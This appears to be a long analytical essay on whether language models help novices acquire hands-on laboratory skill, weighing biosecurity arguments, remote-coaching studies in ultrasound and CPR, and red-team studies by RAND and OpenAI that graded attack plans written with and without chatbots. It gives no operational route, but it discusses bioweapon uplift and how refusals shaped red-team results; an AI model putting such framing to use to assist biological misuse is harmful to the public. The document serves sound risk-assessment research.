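| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Measuring liquids, keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
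| Running a workflow | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol | Adjusting it to new equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | Finding the cause of a problem that no document covers | Years |

The essay's times are estimates based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They are believable for the simpler skills, because many students learn those skills in a term. But people who have worked in laboratories for decades may misjudge how long a beginner would take alone, since few of them learned alone.

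The scale fits the history better than the paper's title suggests. At Stepnogorsk, professionals spent three years adapting a process to a new plant, and the scale allows months to years for adapting a protocol. The laboratories that struggled with the TEA laser already had trained staff, but failures they couldn't explain held them up. In both cases the delay came from the harder skills, so the history gives little reason to think that basic technique stops anyone for long.

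Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, and that novices often need years of practice and a mentor to acquire it. But they argue that an attacker can do without it, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The rest of their argument depends heavily on this claim, which is difficult to debate in public because laying out the full evidence would mean describing the route.

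### Learners with teachers

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are easy to acquire. They point out that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, including high-school pupils, engineer biological systems in an international competition called iGEM. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and sometimes build their own.

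These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn it alone, because most of these learners had teachers. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, looked at research on iGEM teams and found that senior academics usually gave them considerable guidance. Students with a background in biology still did most of the laboratory work. One student who wanted laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short for him to learn the basics and apply them. The number of competitors therefore overstates how many people learn laboratory skills through the competition. Jefferson and colleagues also report that most amateur biologists worked in community laboratories, where they could presumably ask others for help.

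This evidence is more than a decade old, and some of it concerns a harder problem than the one SecureBio has in mind. Another researcher, who followed two iGEM teams, saw repeated cycles of failed experiments, but many failed because the standard biological parts were unreliable. A student building something new with unreliable parts needs to diagnose new failures, which SecureBio puts at the top of its scale. We can't infer from her difficulties how long she would take to learn an established procedure.

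SecureBio estimates that working without supervision takes weeks instead of days, but the scale includes this comparison only for manual techniques. A teacher may save much more time on the harder skills. A learner can use a video to correct how she holds an instrument, but if a culture dies for no obvious reason, she may not know what to search for.

At the 2022 rate, American institutions would produce over 1.3 million biology graduates in ten years. Not all would be good at laboratory work, but a great many would have the basic skills. If those skills were enough for an attack, lack of skill could not explain why biological attacks are so rare. Perhaps very few people with the skills want to harm anyone, or perhaps materials are the obstacle. The simplest route may also need more skill than SecureBio thinks.

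### Single skills and whole projects

The other common reply is that a person can master several techniques and still be unable to complete a project. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that combining the stages is a separate problem, because a shortage of skill or supplies at one stage can disrupt the others. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, which makes the chance that all seven work 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

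But basic laboratory skill can improve the odds of several steps at once. Suppose practice raises the chance of success to 90% in four of the seven steps, while the other three need expert judgement and stay at 50%. The chance of completing all seven is then 0.9⁴ × 0.5³, or about 8%. If all seven needed only basic skill, practice would raise it to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. So this reply is strong if several steps require judgement and much weaker if none do. It isn't enough by itself to show that SecureBio is wrong about the simplest route.

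### What would settle it

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, and Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years. Both could accept the claim in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that outsiders will find the work hard if tacit knowledge remains important, and that the risk of misuse rises if engineering removes the need for it. Neither side thinks that information is enough. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway.

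The two views imply different results for beginners working without a teacher. Suppose researchers gave them several months, ordinary equipment and a harmless project with many stages. If the project requires mostly basic skills and SecureBio's time estimates are right, errors in handling should become uncommon within weeks, and a fair number of participants should finish. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera are right, participants would improve at separate techniques but keep failing when they had to connect the stages or adapt a procedure. The researchers would need to record where each person got stuck, because a low completion rate could result from bad advice, lack of time or lack of skill.

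In the 2025 trial, five novices who had only the internet completed the core tasks in eight weeks. For one task, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 novices with AI help had used the right components and a suitable method, and that 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of manual skill is the overwhelming obstacle for beginners. But the 29 may have been more able than the rest, and this was a single task.

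A longer trial could settle how quickly beginners learn, but not whether the easiest dangerous project is as simple as SecureBio believes. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt that project, and Guerra says end-to-end risk is very hard to test. Researchers would have to use a harmless substitute, and specialists who know the details would have to judge whether it was as difficult as the real project.

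## What can a language model teach through text?

Unlike a manual, which gives every reader the same advice, a language model can ask a learner what went wrong and fit its answer to her case, much as a coach would. But the model usually has only her own account of what happened, and she still has to do the work herself.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a beginner is soldering a wire to a circuit board. She melts solder, a soft metal, onto a copper pad, where it should spread and bond the wire to the copper. Instead it forms a bead. She tells a model, which suggests that the pad was too cold. She heats the pad for longer, and this time the solder spreads.

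This exchange could have failed at several points. She might not have noticed the bead, since a shiny round blob looks neat to someone who has never seen a good joint, and then she would have had no reason to ask. A model can describe beforehand what to look for, but it can't detect that she has overlooked it.

When she describes the problem, she may write only that the solder won't stick, which several faults can cause. She may not mention that she has been touching the iron to the solder instead of the pad, because she doesn't know this matters. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns of the same problem in medicine, where patients may give a chatbot incomplete or misleading information. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 the kind of incomplete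 descriptions that people use to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. Newer models may do better, particularly if they prompt users for the missing details.

Some things are hard to put into words. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about using AI in laboratory and field work. One, a student working with robots in deserts and on volcanoes, couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT with mechanical faults because she couldn't describe how the robot moved.

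The model then has to infer a cause. A bead can come from too little heat or from dirty metal, so a good adviser would ask a question before choosing one. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of tutoring chatbots, includes cases where the chatbot starts teaching without asking what the student has tried, approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children worked on exercises in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Google's Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. Of Gemini's 1,170 replies in the classroom, 555 concerned work that contained a mistake. It missed the mistake in 371 of those, about two thirds, and clearly identified it in 151. In a small pilot, it missed only 8 of 45.

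Even correct advice takes manual skill to follow. "Heat the pad and the wire together, then feed in the solder" is easy to understand, but the learner has to hold the iron steady and judge the right moment, and she will probably get it wrong a few times.

Finally, she has to see the result soon enough to learn from it. Solder spreads or beads within seconds, but one of the scientists told Hou and colleagues that his supervisor would look at his devices a week after he had built them, and by then he had forgotten what he had done. Quick results also help the learner and the model correct earlier mistakes. If the first diagnosis is wrong, the second bead of solder gives them new evidence, and a follow-up question may bring out the detail she left out.

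### What a model adds to a manual

A soldering manual might discuss heat in one chapter and cleaning in another, while the most useful tip about a learner's iron is in an old forum post. A model can bring these together and leave out what doesn't apply. The learner can also ask what an unfamiliar word means, or send a photograph of the bead when she doesn't know the word she would need to look it up in the manual's index.

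Two of the people Hou and colleagues interviewed had used ChatGPT in roughly this way. A primate researcher building an apparatus in the field asked it aloud which tool and blade would cut acrylic. A psychologist was about to cancel a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card when ChatGPT gave her a list of possible causes and workarounds. Both were working outside their training and would soon find out whether the advice worked.

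The scientists were more sceptical about using AI for the physical work they knew best, for three main reasons. A mistake could waste too much work, as for a neuroscientist who spends months training a rat before an operation that takes eight hours or more. Devices were impractical in some workplaces, and clean rooms banned phones and laptops. Many thought that AI could not match their tacit knowledge. This last point is an opinion, since the interviewers didn't test anyone's work with and without AI, and several of the scientists rarely used it.

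A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about diagnosis. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others. But the 68 participants were typically in their eighth semester, so they already knew a lot of medicine. The trial shows how much a model can help a partly trained person infer a cause, which is only one step of the exchange.

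### What text, images, speech and video can carry

Different media lose different things. For soldering, the comparison might look like this:

| Medium | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Order of steps, temperatures, possible causes of a fault | Shape, movement and timing |
| Still image | What a good joint looks like | How to make one |
| Speech | Instructions while both hands are busy | Anything she needs to check again |
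| Demonstration video | How to move the iron | What is wrong with her own joint |
| Live video of the learner | Mistakes she hasn't noticed | Pressure, resistance and heat |

*Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these media in a study of 24 people. Participants wore headsets while they made a matcha latte and rice cakes, laid a table and arranged flowers. For two of the tasks, each participant saw AI-generated images and videos based on a view of their own table. For the other two, they saw stills and clips from YouTube tutorials. The text and spoken instructions were the same throughout.

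Participants wanted images when they were unsure what a step should produce, and video when they were unsure how to do it, such as how to roll dough or tie a bouquet. Some relied on text because they could reread it and work at their own pace. Speech suited one person who could listen while working, but another found it hard to listen while concentrating on hand movements. Someone else was still carrying out an earlier action when the narration reached its third sentence.

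The generated pictures also improved the work. On average, participants met 93% of the criteria for each step with them and 87% with the YouTube material, though they were no faster. Nine of 12 made properly round rice cakes with the generated guidance, compared with 4 of 12 without it. But only 6 of 12 put the dessert spoon and fork in the right places, compared with 10 of 12 who saw the ordinary tutorial. Wu and colleagues treat these differences between tasks as exploratory, but suggest that a picture of the learner's own materials helps most when the result depends on those materials, and less when there is a standard arrangement to copy.

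With live video, a model could point out mistakes that a learner doesn't notice. *GuideMe* (2026), a benchmark covering cooking, handling objects, daily tasks and fitness, tests whether a model can give instructions, monitor what a person does, spot errors and correct them. But scores on such benchmarks can be misleading. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) tested a timer that doesn't use the video. It reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step and marks the step finished at 30 seconds. On one benchmark, it scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published result, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. The timer would be useless for coaching because it never confirmed a correctly done step at the right time, but its score shows that a model could get a similar result without identifying what the person did wrong.

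Chen also found that Qwen3.8-Max, the best general-purpose model in the tests, raised false alarms on more than half of the steps that people had done correctly. The problem seems to lie in how developers train the models rather than in video itself. When Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments taken equally long after a step began, it could tell a finished step from an unfinished one in at least 90% of new pairs. It did worse at recognising mistakes, scoring about 76%. Chen did not test the leading American models, which may do better.

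None of these media conveys touch. A camera can show the angle of the soldering iron but not how hard the learner is pressing, and a human coach on a video call has the same difficulty.

### Putting experts' unstated rules into words

Hou and colleagues argue that unwritten knowledge can't be in the text a language model learns from. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* similarly points out that senior doctors pass on much of their skill to trainees without anyone recording it. But people sometimes record an expert's decisions but not the reasons for them, and a model may be able to work out the expert's rule from those decisions.

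*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this with mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to extract the experts' way of thinking, and it produced an eight-step guide that included acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions. They compared this guide with a three-step one that other researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

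The analysis covered 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Most received one of the guides, and each person then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average gap between the experts' scores and the novices'.

| Guide the novices received | Gap to experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
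| From the model, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| From the model, with the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From the model, with the conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, although the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were equally good. The conversations clearly mattered, because the guide the model wrote without them was no better than the experts' guide.

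However, the model's guide beat the experts' own guide mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies in the best group began with a phrase such as "Good try". Encouragement like this is common teaching advice, and the experts' guide also mentioned it, but as one option in a long list. The model may have made a familiar idea easier to apply, which would be valuable but is different from discovering something that experts can't put into words. There is some evidence that the model's guide offered more than politeness, because when GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, it scored higher for usefulness with this guide than with general tutoring tips.

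The scoring has a similar weakness. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of GPT-4o's scores and agreed with them fairly closely on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less on usefulness (0.54). The novices also wrote their replies just after reading a guide, so we don't know whether they remembered it later.

More importantly for manual skill, everything the expert tutors did was in the text, so a model could detect the whole difference between their replies and the novices'. An equivalent record of expert soldering would have to include the pressure and temperature at the tip of the iron. The study is therefore much better evidence that models can pass on judgement, such as when to reheat a joint or start again, than that they can pass on manual skill.

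### Can a novice tell wrong advice from right?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that people who lack knowledge of a field can't judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. She says recent experiments have found critical errors in that guidance that a non-expert would miss, but she doesn't name the experiments.

One reply is that a learner doesn't have to recognise wrong advice when she reads it, because she can try it and see whether it works. If she follows a model's advice to use less heat and the solder beads again, she has some evidence that the advice was wrong. But a beginner also fails when the advice is right, so she learns less from a failure than an expert would.

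Suppose that a model's advice is right 80% of the time, that wrong advice never works, and that a beginner following right advice succeeds on 20% of her attempts. After one failure, the chance that the advice was wrong is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24%. If her attempts are independent, that chance is only about 43% after five failures, so her own technique is still the more likely cause. For a practised person who succeeds 90% of the time with right advice, the chance that the advice was wrong is about 71% after a single failure.

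Generated pictures create the same uncertainty. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues easily dismissed a cup that gained a second handle. But one saw a ball of dough that looked larger and more perfect than the real material seemed able to produce, and another didn't know what to do when the matcha didn't sieve as smoothly as in the video. They couldn't easily tell whether the guidance was unrealistic or they were doing something wrong.

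Programming gives faster and clearer feedback than most physical work, but a learner may still not understand it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who passed an error message back to a chatbot and received a corrected program. But it also warns that students can be left with an error message they can't understand while the chatbot claims to have fixed the problem. In another case, a chatbot repeatedly failed to solve an exercise and then claimed that the faulty code was already correct, so a beginner who believed it would have stopped trying.

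Trial and error also fails to reveal some mistakes. A solder joint may work today and crack next month. An unnecessary step does no visible harm, so the learner may keep doing it for years. The worst case is wrong advice about what success looks like. If the model told her that a good joint is a round bead, every bad joint would look right to her. She could discover the error by testing the joint another way, such as pulling on the wire, but only if she thought to do so.

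So the objection is strongest for tasks that are slow or expensive, or where a bad result looks like a good one, and much weaker for tasks like the scientist's acrylic cutting, where attempts are quick and inexpensive and failure is obvious.

### Does the model itself know how?

On most philosophical accounts, a language model doesn't know how to solder. If know-how is ability, a model without hands lacks it. If know-how is knowledge of a way one could do the task oneself, the model lacks it because there is no such way. It resembles Noë's ski instructor, who could never do the jumps and knows only how they are done. But a model can find the likely cause of a bad joint from a description, so these arguments don't apply to that task.

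A learner can benefit from a model's advice even if the model can't do the task itself, as long as the advice is correct and she can follow it. People often coach others to do things they can't do themselves. But none of the laboratories Collins studied learned to build its laser from someone who had never built one. A model has an advantage over such a person because its training text includes accounts by many people who have done the work. If they all left out the same detail, though, the model can't discover it by doing the work by hand. It can suggest things to try, but the learner has to do the experiments unless software can carry out the task.

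## What does remote coaching of novices by human experts show?

People coached novices from a distance long before language models existed. Ultrasound specialists have guided astronauts through scans, and emergency dispatchers talk callers through chest compressions. The coach can't touch anything or take over, so these cases show how far words and pictures can replace hands-on training.

A study can show what coaching adds by comparing coached novices with uncoached ones. If it compares them only with experts, it shows how much skill they still lack but not how much the coaching helped, since they might have managed fairly well alone.

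### Astronauts with an ultrasound probe

An ultrasound operator holds a probe against the skin and watches a moving picture of what is underneath. A slight tilt can lose the view of the heart, so specialists need a lot of practice. The International Space Station has a scanner but no specialist to use it. *Point-of-care ultrasound use in austere environments* reports that in 2003, astronauts successfully scanned themselves and their crewmates with live help from mission control. Their training on Earth includes only about four hours on ultrasound.

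*Patient Self-Performed Point-of-Care Ultrasound* describes an astronaut moving the probe while an expert on the ground watches the picture form, corrects the movement and interprets the result. The astronaut therefore doesn't need to know what a good picture looks like. *Low Earth Orbit Communication Satellites* reports that some people at first doubted untrained operators could do this, but that later work on the station produced pictures good enough for diagnosis.

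The evidence from space is thin. *Point-of-care ultrasound use in austere environments* found only 12 studies, few of them experiments, and astronauts are unusually capable novices. *Systematic review of the use of ultrasound for venous assessment*, which covers screening for blood clots, did not consider crews guided only by voice comparable to operators on Earth. It contrasted the crews' roughly three hours of familiarisation with an accreditation standard that expects a doctor to have interpreted 300 cases. But this judgement was about qualifications, so the astronauts' images might still have been adequate.

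Engineers have also found ways to reduce what the astronaut has to do. *Augmented reality-based software (Echo-QR) for guiding the echographic probe* describes a method in which the astronaut only puts the probe in the right place, and a specialist on the ground turns it using a motor. This suggests that the probe's fine angle is harder to convey in words than its position. Far from Earth, live coaching becomes impractical because signals take too long to arrive, so astronauts rely on a video tutorial that they watch just before the scan.

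In a similar test on Earth, a cardiologist guided three trainees over a video call as they scanned the hearts of 27 people (Mai, Ahn and colleagues, 2013, *Feasibility of Remote Real-Time Guidance of a Cardiac Examination Performed by Novices*). The trainees got adequate images for 122 of 135 views (90%), compared with 130 (96%) for a professional. However, the guided examinations detected only about two thirds of the abnormalities that standard heart scans found. Some of those misses may be due to the pocket-sized device or the short examination rather than the trainees' technique.

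*Telementored ultrasonography* describes a study by Choo and colleagues in which 33 intensive care nurses with no ultrasound training scanned a simulator. With a mentor's help, 32 of the 33 examinations identified the heart problem. Neither study included novices who scanned without help, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the coaching.

### A voice on the telephone

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher can tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until an ambulance arrives. The callers are members of the public, and many have never given CPR.

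*Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* reviewed 14 studies. Patients survived with their brain function intact more often when a dispatcher guided a bystander through CPR than when no bystander gave CPR. All five studies that adjusted for known differences between the two groups found this. But patients did better still when a bystander gave CPR without a dispatcher's help.

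Part of that second gap comes from differences between the emergencies, such as whether anybody saw the person collapse, and the gap shrank when researchers adjusted for them. More of the people who start CPR unprompted have probably taken a first-aid course, but some haven't, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much training helps. Guided helpers probably also start later, because the dispatcher first has to recognise the problem and explain what to do. Barham, Bailey and Graham (2019), in *Does dispatcher-assisted bystander CPR improve outcomes from adult out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, looked at six papers and found that results varied between dispatch systems.

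Recognising the problem is difficult for someone who can't see the patient. In *Telephone-assisted CPR*, Maier, Luger and Baubin (2016) reviewed 42 studies and found that the main reason dispatchers miss a cardiac arrest is agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart stops. A caller who hears gasping may honestly say that the patient is breathing, and the dispatcher may then give advice for the wrong emergency.

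In CPR, clumsy compressions are also usually better than none, so remote coaching can save lives even if the helper performs much worse than a trained person. This would be less true of a project in which one poor step ruins everything that follows.

### Adding a live view

A trial on a simulator gives a cleaner test of what the coach gains by seeing the work. In *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring* (Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 20 first responders performed an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. Each did it twice, amid smoke and the noise of gunfire, while a surgeon guided them remotely. They had only a speakerphone in one attempt, and in the other they also wore a headset that sent the surgeon a live view and displayed the surgeon's drawings on the patient's body.

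The analysis covered 19 of them. With the headset, 17 met all the critical criteria, compared with 12 when they had audio alone. They took about four and a half minutes either way. The surgeons who could see made an average of four corrections per person, such as telling someone who thought he had finished that he still had a check to do. They also spent 107 seconds giving guidance, compared with 57 with audio alone.

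Only two of the ten steps showed a statistically significant difference, and both needed close visual checking. Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the responders already knew how to do some of the other steps. All the responders had some medical training, and some had practised the procedure up to seven times. Everyone in the analysis had a coach, so the trial shows what a live view and drawings add to spoken coaching for people who mostly know the basics. It can't separate the effect of the view from that of the drawings.

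Remote coaching may be a closer substitute for in-person teaching when the learner already has the underlying skills. *Evolving robotic surgery training and improving patient safety* cites a study in which surgical residents with a remote mentor did significantly better than residents without one. It also cites a review in which 9 of 11 studies found that operations took no longer with a remote mentor than with one on site.

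### Software as the coach

In heart ultrasound, software has taken over the coach's role. *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial in which eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients. The software gave them instructions for moving the probe, showed a meter of picture quality and recorded automatically when the picture was good enough. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

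*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that this figure measures whether experts could use the pictures to answer a few basic questions. The trial did not test whether the resulting diagnoses were correct or patients did better.

In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested a different program, again with eight nurses and 240 patients. Every scan was adequate for the four main questions. But only 78.3% of the nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size of the large vein that returns blood to the heart, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the program.

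The nurses seem to have relied heavily on the program's judgement. The clips it recorded automatically were of diagnostic quality 99.7% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those the nurses recorded manually. The nurses may have recorded manually mostly in harder cases, so the gap probably exaggerates how much worse their own judgement was.

*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025) reports similar success. Nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists guided by the software got diagnostic-quality scans of 98.3% of 176 patients, a rate not significantly different from that of experts. This study also had no group of novices working without the software.

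*Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) did include such a group. The researchers gave 38 junior doctors a portable scanner for two weeks, and half of the scanners had software that showed how to move the probe. Before and after the two weeks, the doctors tried to get five views of the heart on a different make of scanner, so that the test would measure skill rather than familiarity with the device.

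| Result (times and scores are medians) | With guidance: before → after | Without guidance: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the five views | 239 → 151 seconds | 264 → 267 seconds |
| Picture quality, out of 25 | 13 → 15 | 11 → 11 |
| Views they failed to get | 18 → 1 | 4 → 8 |

Both groups used their scanners only about five times, but the unguided doctors didn't get any faster. This fits the evidence that practice helps much less when learners can't tell what they did wrong. The guided doctors appear to have learned something they could use on another machine. But the trial was small, and everyone scanned the same person, who was fairly easy to scan.

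The first test also shows that uncoached beginners can do more than one might expect. The 38 doctors reported that they got 168 of the 190 views before they had practised, although the pictures were often poor. If other beginners are similar, a trial that compares guided nurses only with experts could make the software's contribution look larger than it is.

Studies from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, health workers in rural and remote communities scanned 181 people after a day in a laboratory and online lessons and mentoring. Their pictures were good enough for diagnosis in 72% of views from beside the breastbone and 55% from the tip of the heart. Physicians got better pictures than the other operators, and results improved after the first ten scans.

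Other programs did not help novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* found that novices scanning the abdomen took a median of 85 seconds with AI help and 53 without it, and their pictures were no better. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, found that AI help improved the heart pictures taken by 10 experienced residents but not those taken by 14 novices.

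One possible reason is the type of advice. A novice can follow an arrow that shows which way to turn the probe, but a label on an organ or a score for the picture is useful mainly to someone who already knows how to get a better picture. These studies also measured only the immediate effect, whereas Kumar and colleagues gave their doctors two weeks.

### How similar is coaching by a language model?

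Ultrasound is unusually well suited to remote coaching because the coach and the novice both see the result of each movement on the screen. In most manual work, the coach sees the novice's hands on camera and has to infer whether the work is going well.

A language model that works only through text is more like the dispatcher. An honest but incomplete description can mislead it, just as gasping misleads a dispatcher. Live video would make the model more like the surgeon with the headset view, but only if it could recognise mistakes reliably.

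The human coaches also noticed problems that the novice hadn't asked about. In the headset trial, the surgeons sometimes saw that a responder was using the wrong instrument and said so. The heart software can do something similar because its developers trained it on more than 50,000 heart scans that specialists had labelled. No such collection exists for most practical tasks. The ultrasound trials are therefore good evidence that software trained on such data can coach a manual task, but much weaker evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can.

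In all these studies of ultrasound and surgery, someone else chose the equipment and checked that it worked. *Ultrasound Biomicroscopy as a Novel, Potential Modality* describes astronauts setting up a laptop, monitor and probes, which the experts on the ground presumably knew well. A person working alone has to choose and check his own equipment. A model can advise him on what to buy, but it may not detect a faulty part or a mistake in his setup.

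The novices had often had some in-person teaching too. In *Teleguided Point-of-Care Ultrasound for Fluid Assessment in Geriatric Inpatients*, two nurses and two medical students with no ultrasound experience first had about an hour of training, including a live demonstration and two supervised scans each. Nurses and medical students also know anatomy and how to position a patient, so they start well ahead of someone with no relevant background.

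The tasks were also short. The emergency airway procedure took under five minutes, and scans on the space station last 20 to 50 minutes. An expert can watch closely for that long, but few could do so every day for months. A model has an advantage because it is available at any hour and a user can ask it the same question repeatedly. Someone with a harmful purpose would also struggle to find a human expert willing to coach him, though a model may refuse too.

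Feedback was faster than in almost any other kind of work. The software Kumar and colleagues tested processed 15 to 30 pictures a second, so it could adjust its guidance at least 3,600 times during a four-minute scan. In CPR the feedback is poorer, because a dispatcher may hear only the caller counting, but the caller can correct the rhythm at once.

### Mistakes that appear days later

Long procedures with delayed results are the hardest case for the analogy, and none of these studies tested one. Suppose a beginner makes a bowl, lets it dry for a week and fires it in a kiln, where it cracks. She knows that something went wrong but may not know what. If each attempt takes ten days, she gets only six results in two months.

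Suppose the work has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that will ruin the bowl but stay hidden until the firing. Her chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A coach who watched her and caught four out of five of these mistakes in time would raise it to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An adviser who hears only about the finished bowl can warn her about common mistakes but can't catch the ones she makes anyway.

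But the same adviser might be very useful after a failure. Suppose she keeps making the same mistake and doesn't know which of the ten steps it is in. If she changes one step per attempt, she will need 5.5 attempts on average to find it, or 55 days. If a model that never saw her work can narrow the possibilities to two from her description of the crack, she will need 1.5 attempts on average, or 15 days. Good diagnosis saves more time when each attempt is slow.

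This depends on whether the cause can be identified from the crack and whether she describes the crack well. If the model's advice sounds confident but is wrong, she loses another ten days each time she follows it. She may also make different mistakes on different attempts, in which case fixing one step won't be enough.

A model could also suggest ways to get feedback sooner. For example, she could cut a practice bowl in half while the clay is wet and measure the thickness of the base. She would then see within minutes a fault that she would otherwise discover in the kiln, and she could practise the shaping many times in an afternoon. Other faults may have no early check that a beginner can do reliably, so she would still have to wait for the firing to find them.

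## What do studies that grade written plans tell us?

A long practical task takes weeks to observe, and researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. To find out how much a model would help, they have often asked people to write a plan instead. Specialists grade plans written with and without a model against a rubric, which lists what a good plan should contain and how many points each item earns. Romero-Severson and colleagues call any gain from the model knowledge-based uplift, because nobody carries out the plan.

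### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early study of this kind at the research organisation RAND. It used two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, each team in one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks to write their plans, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

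Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1, meaning unworkable, to 9, meaning flawless. They met for two days to discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given 2.88.

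| Scenario | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, slightly less than the 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

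Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. From the scores in the table, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A team's members seemed to matter more than its tools. An extra team of people experienced with language models scored 5.24, the highest of all, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its strong biology score to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the chatbot. Its plan also didn't go through the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

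Two other extra teams, which knew little about biology or language models, scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot. No team with so little knowledge worked without one, so we can't tell whether the chatbot helped them.

Chatbot A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary web searches. The result is therefore better evidence about chatbots with their safeguards on than about what the models knew. Chatbot B was more forthcoming, and one team told the researchers that it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve.

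### OpenAI's hundred participants

The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study of GPT-4. It involved 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that OpenAI graded only parts of plans.

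Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the tacit details needed to carry them out). Because the answers were written, these details can only have been weak tacit knowledge.

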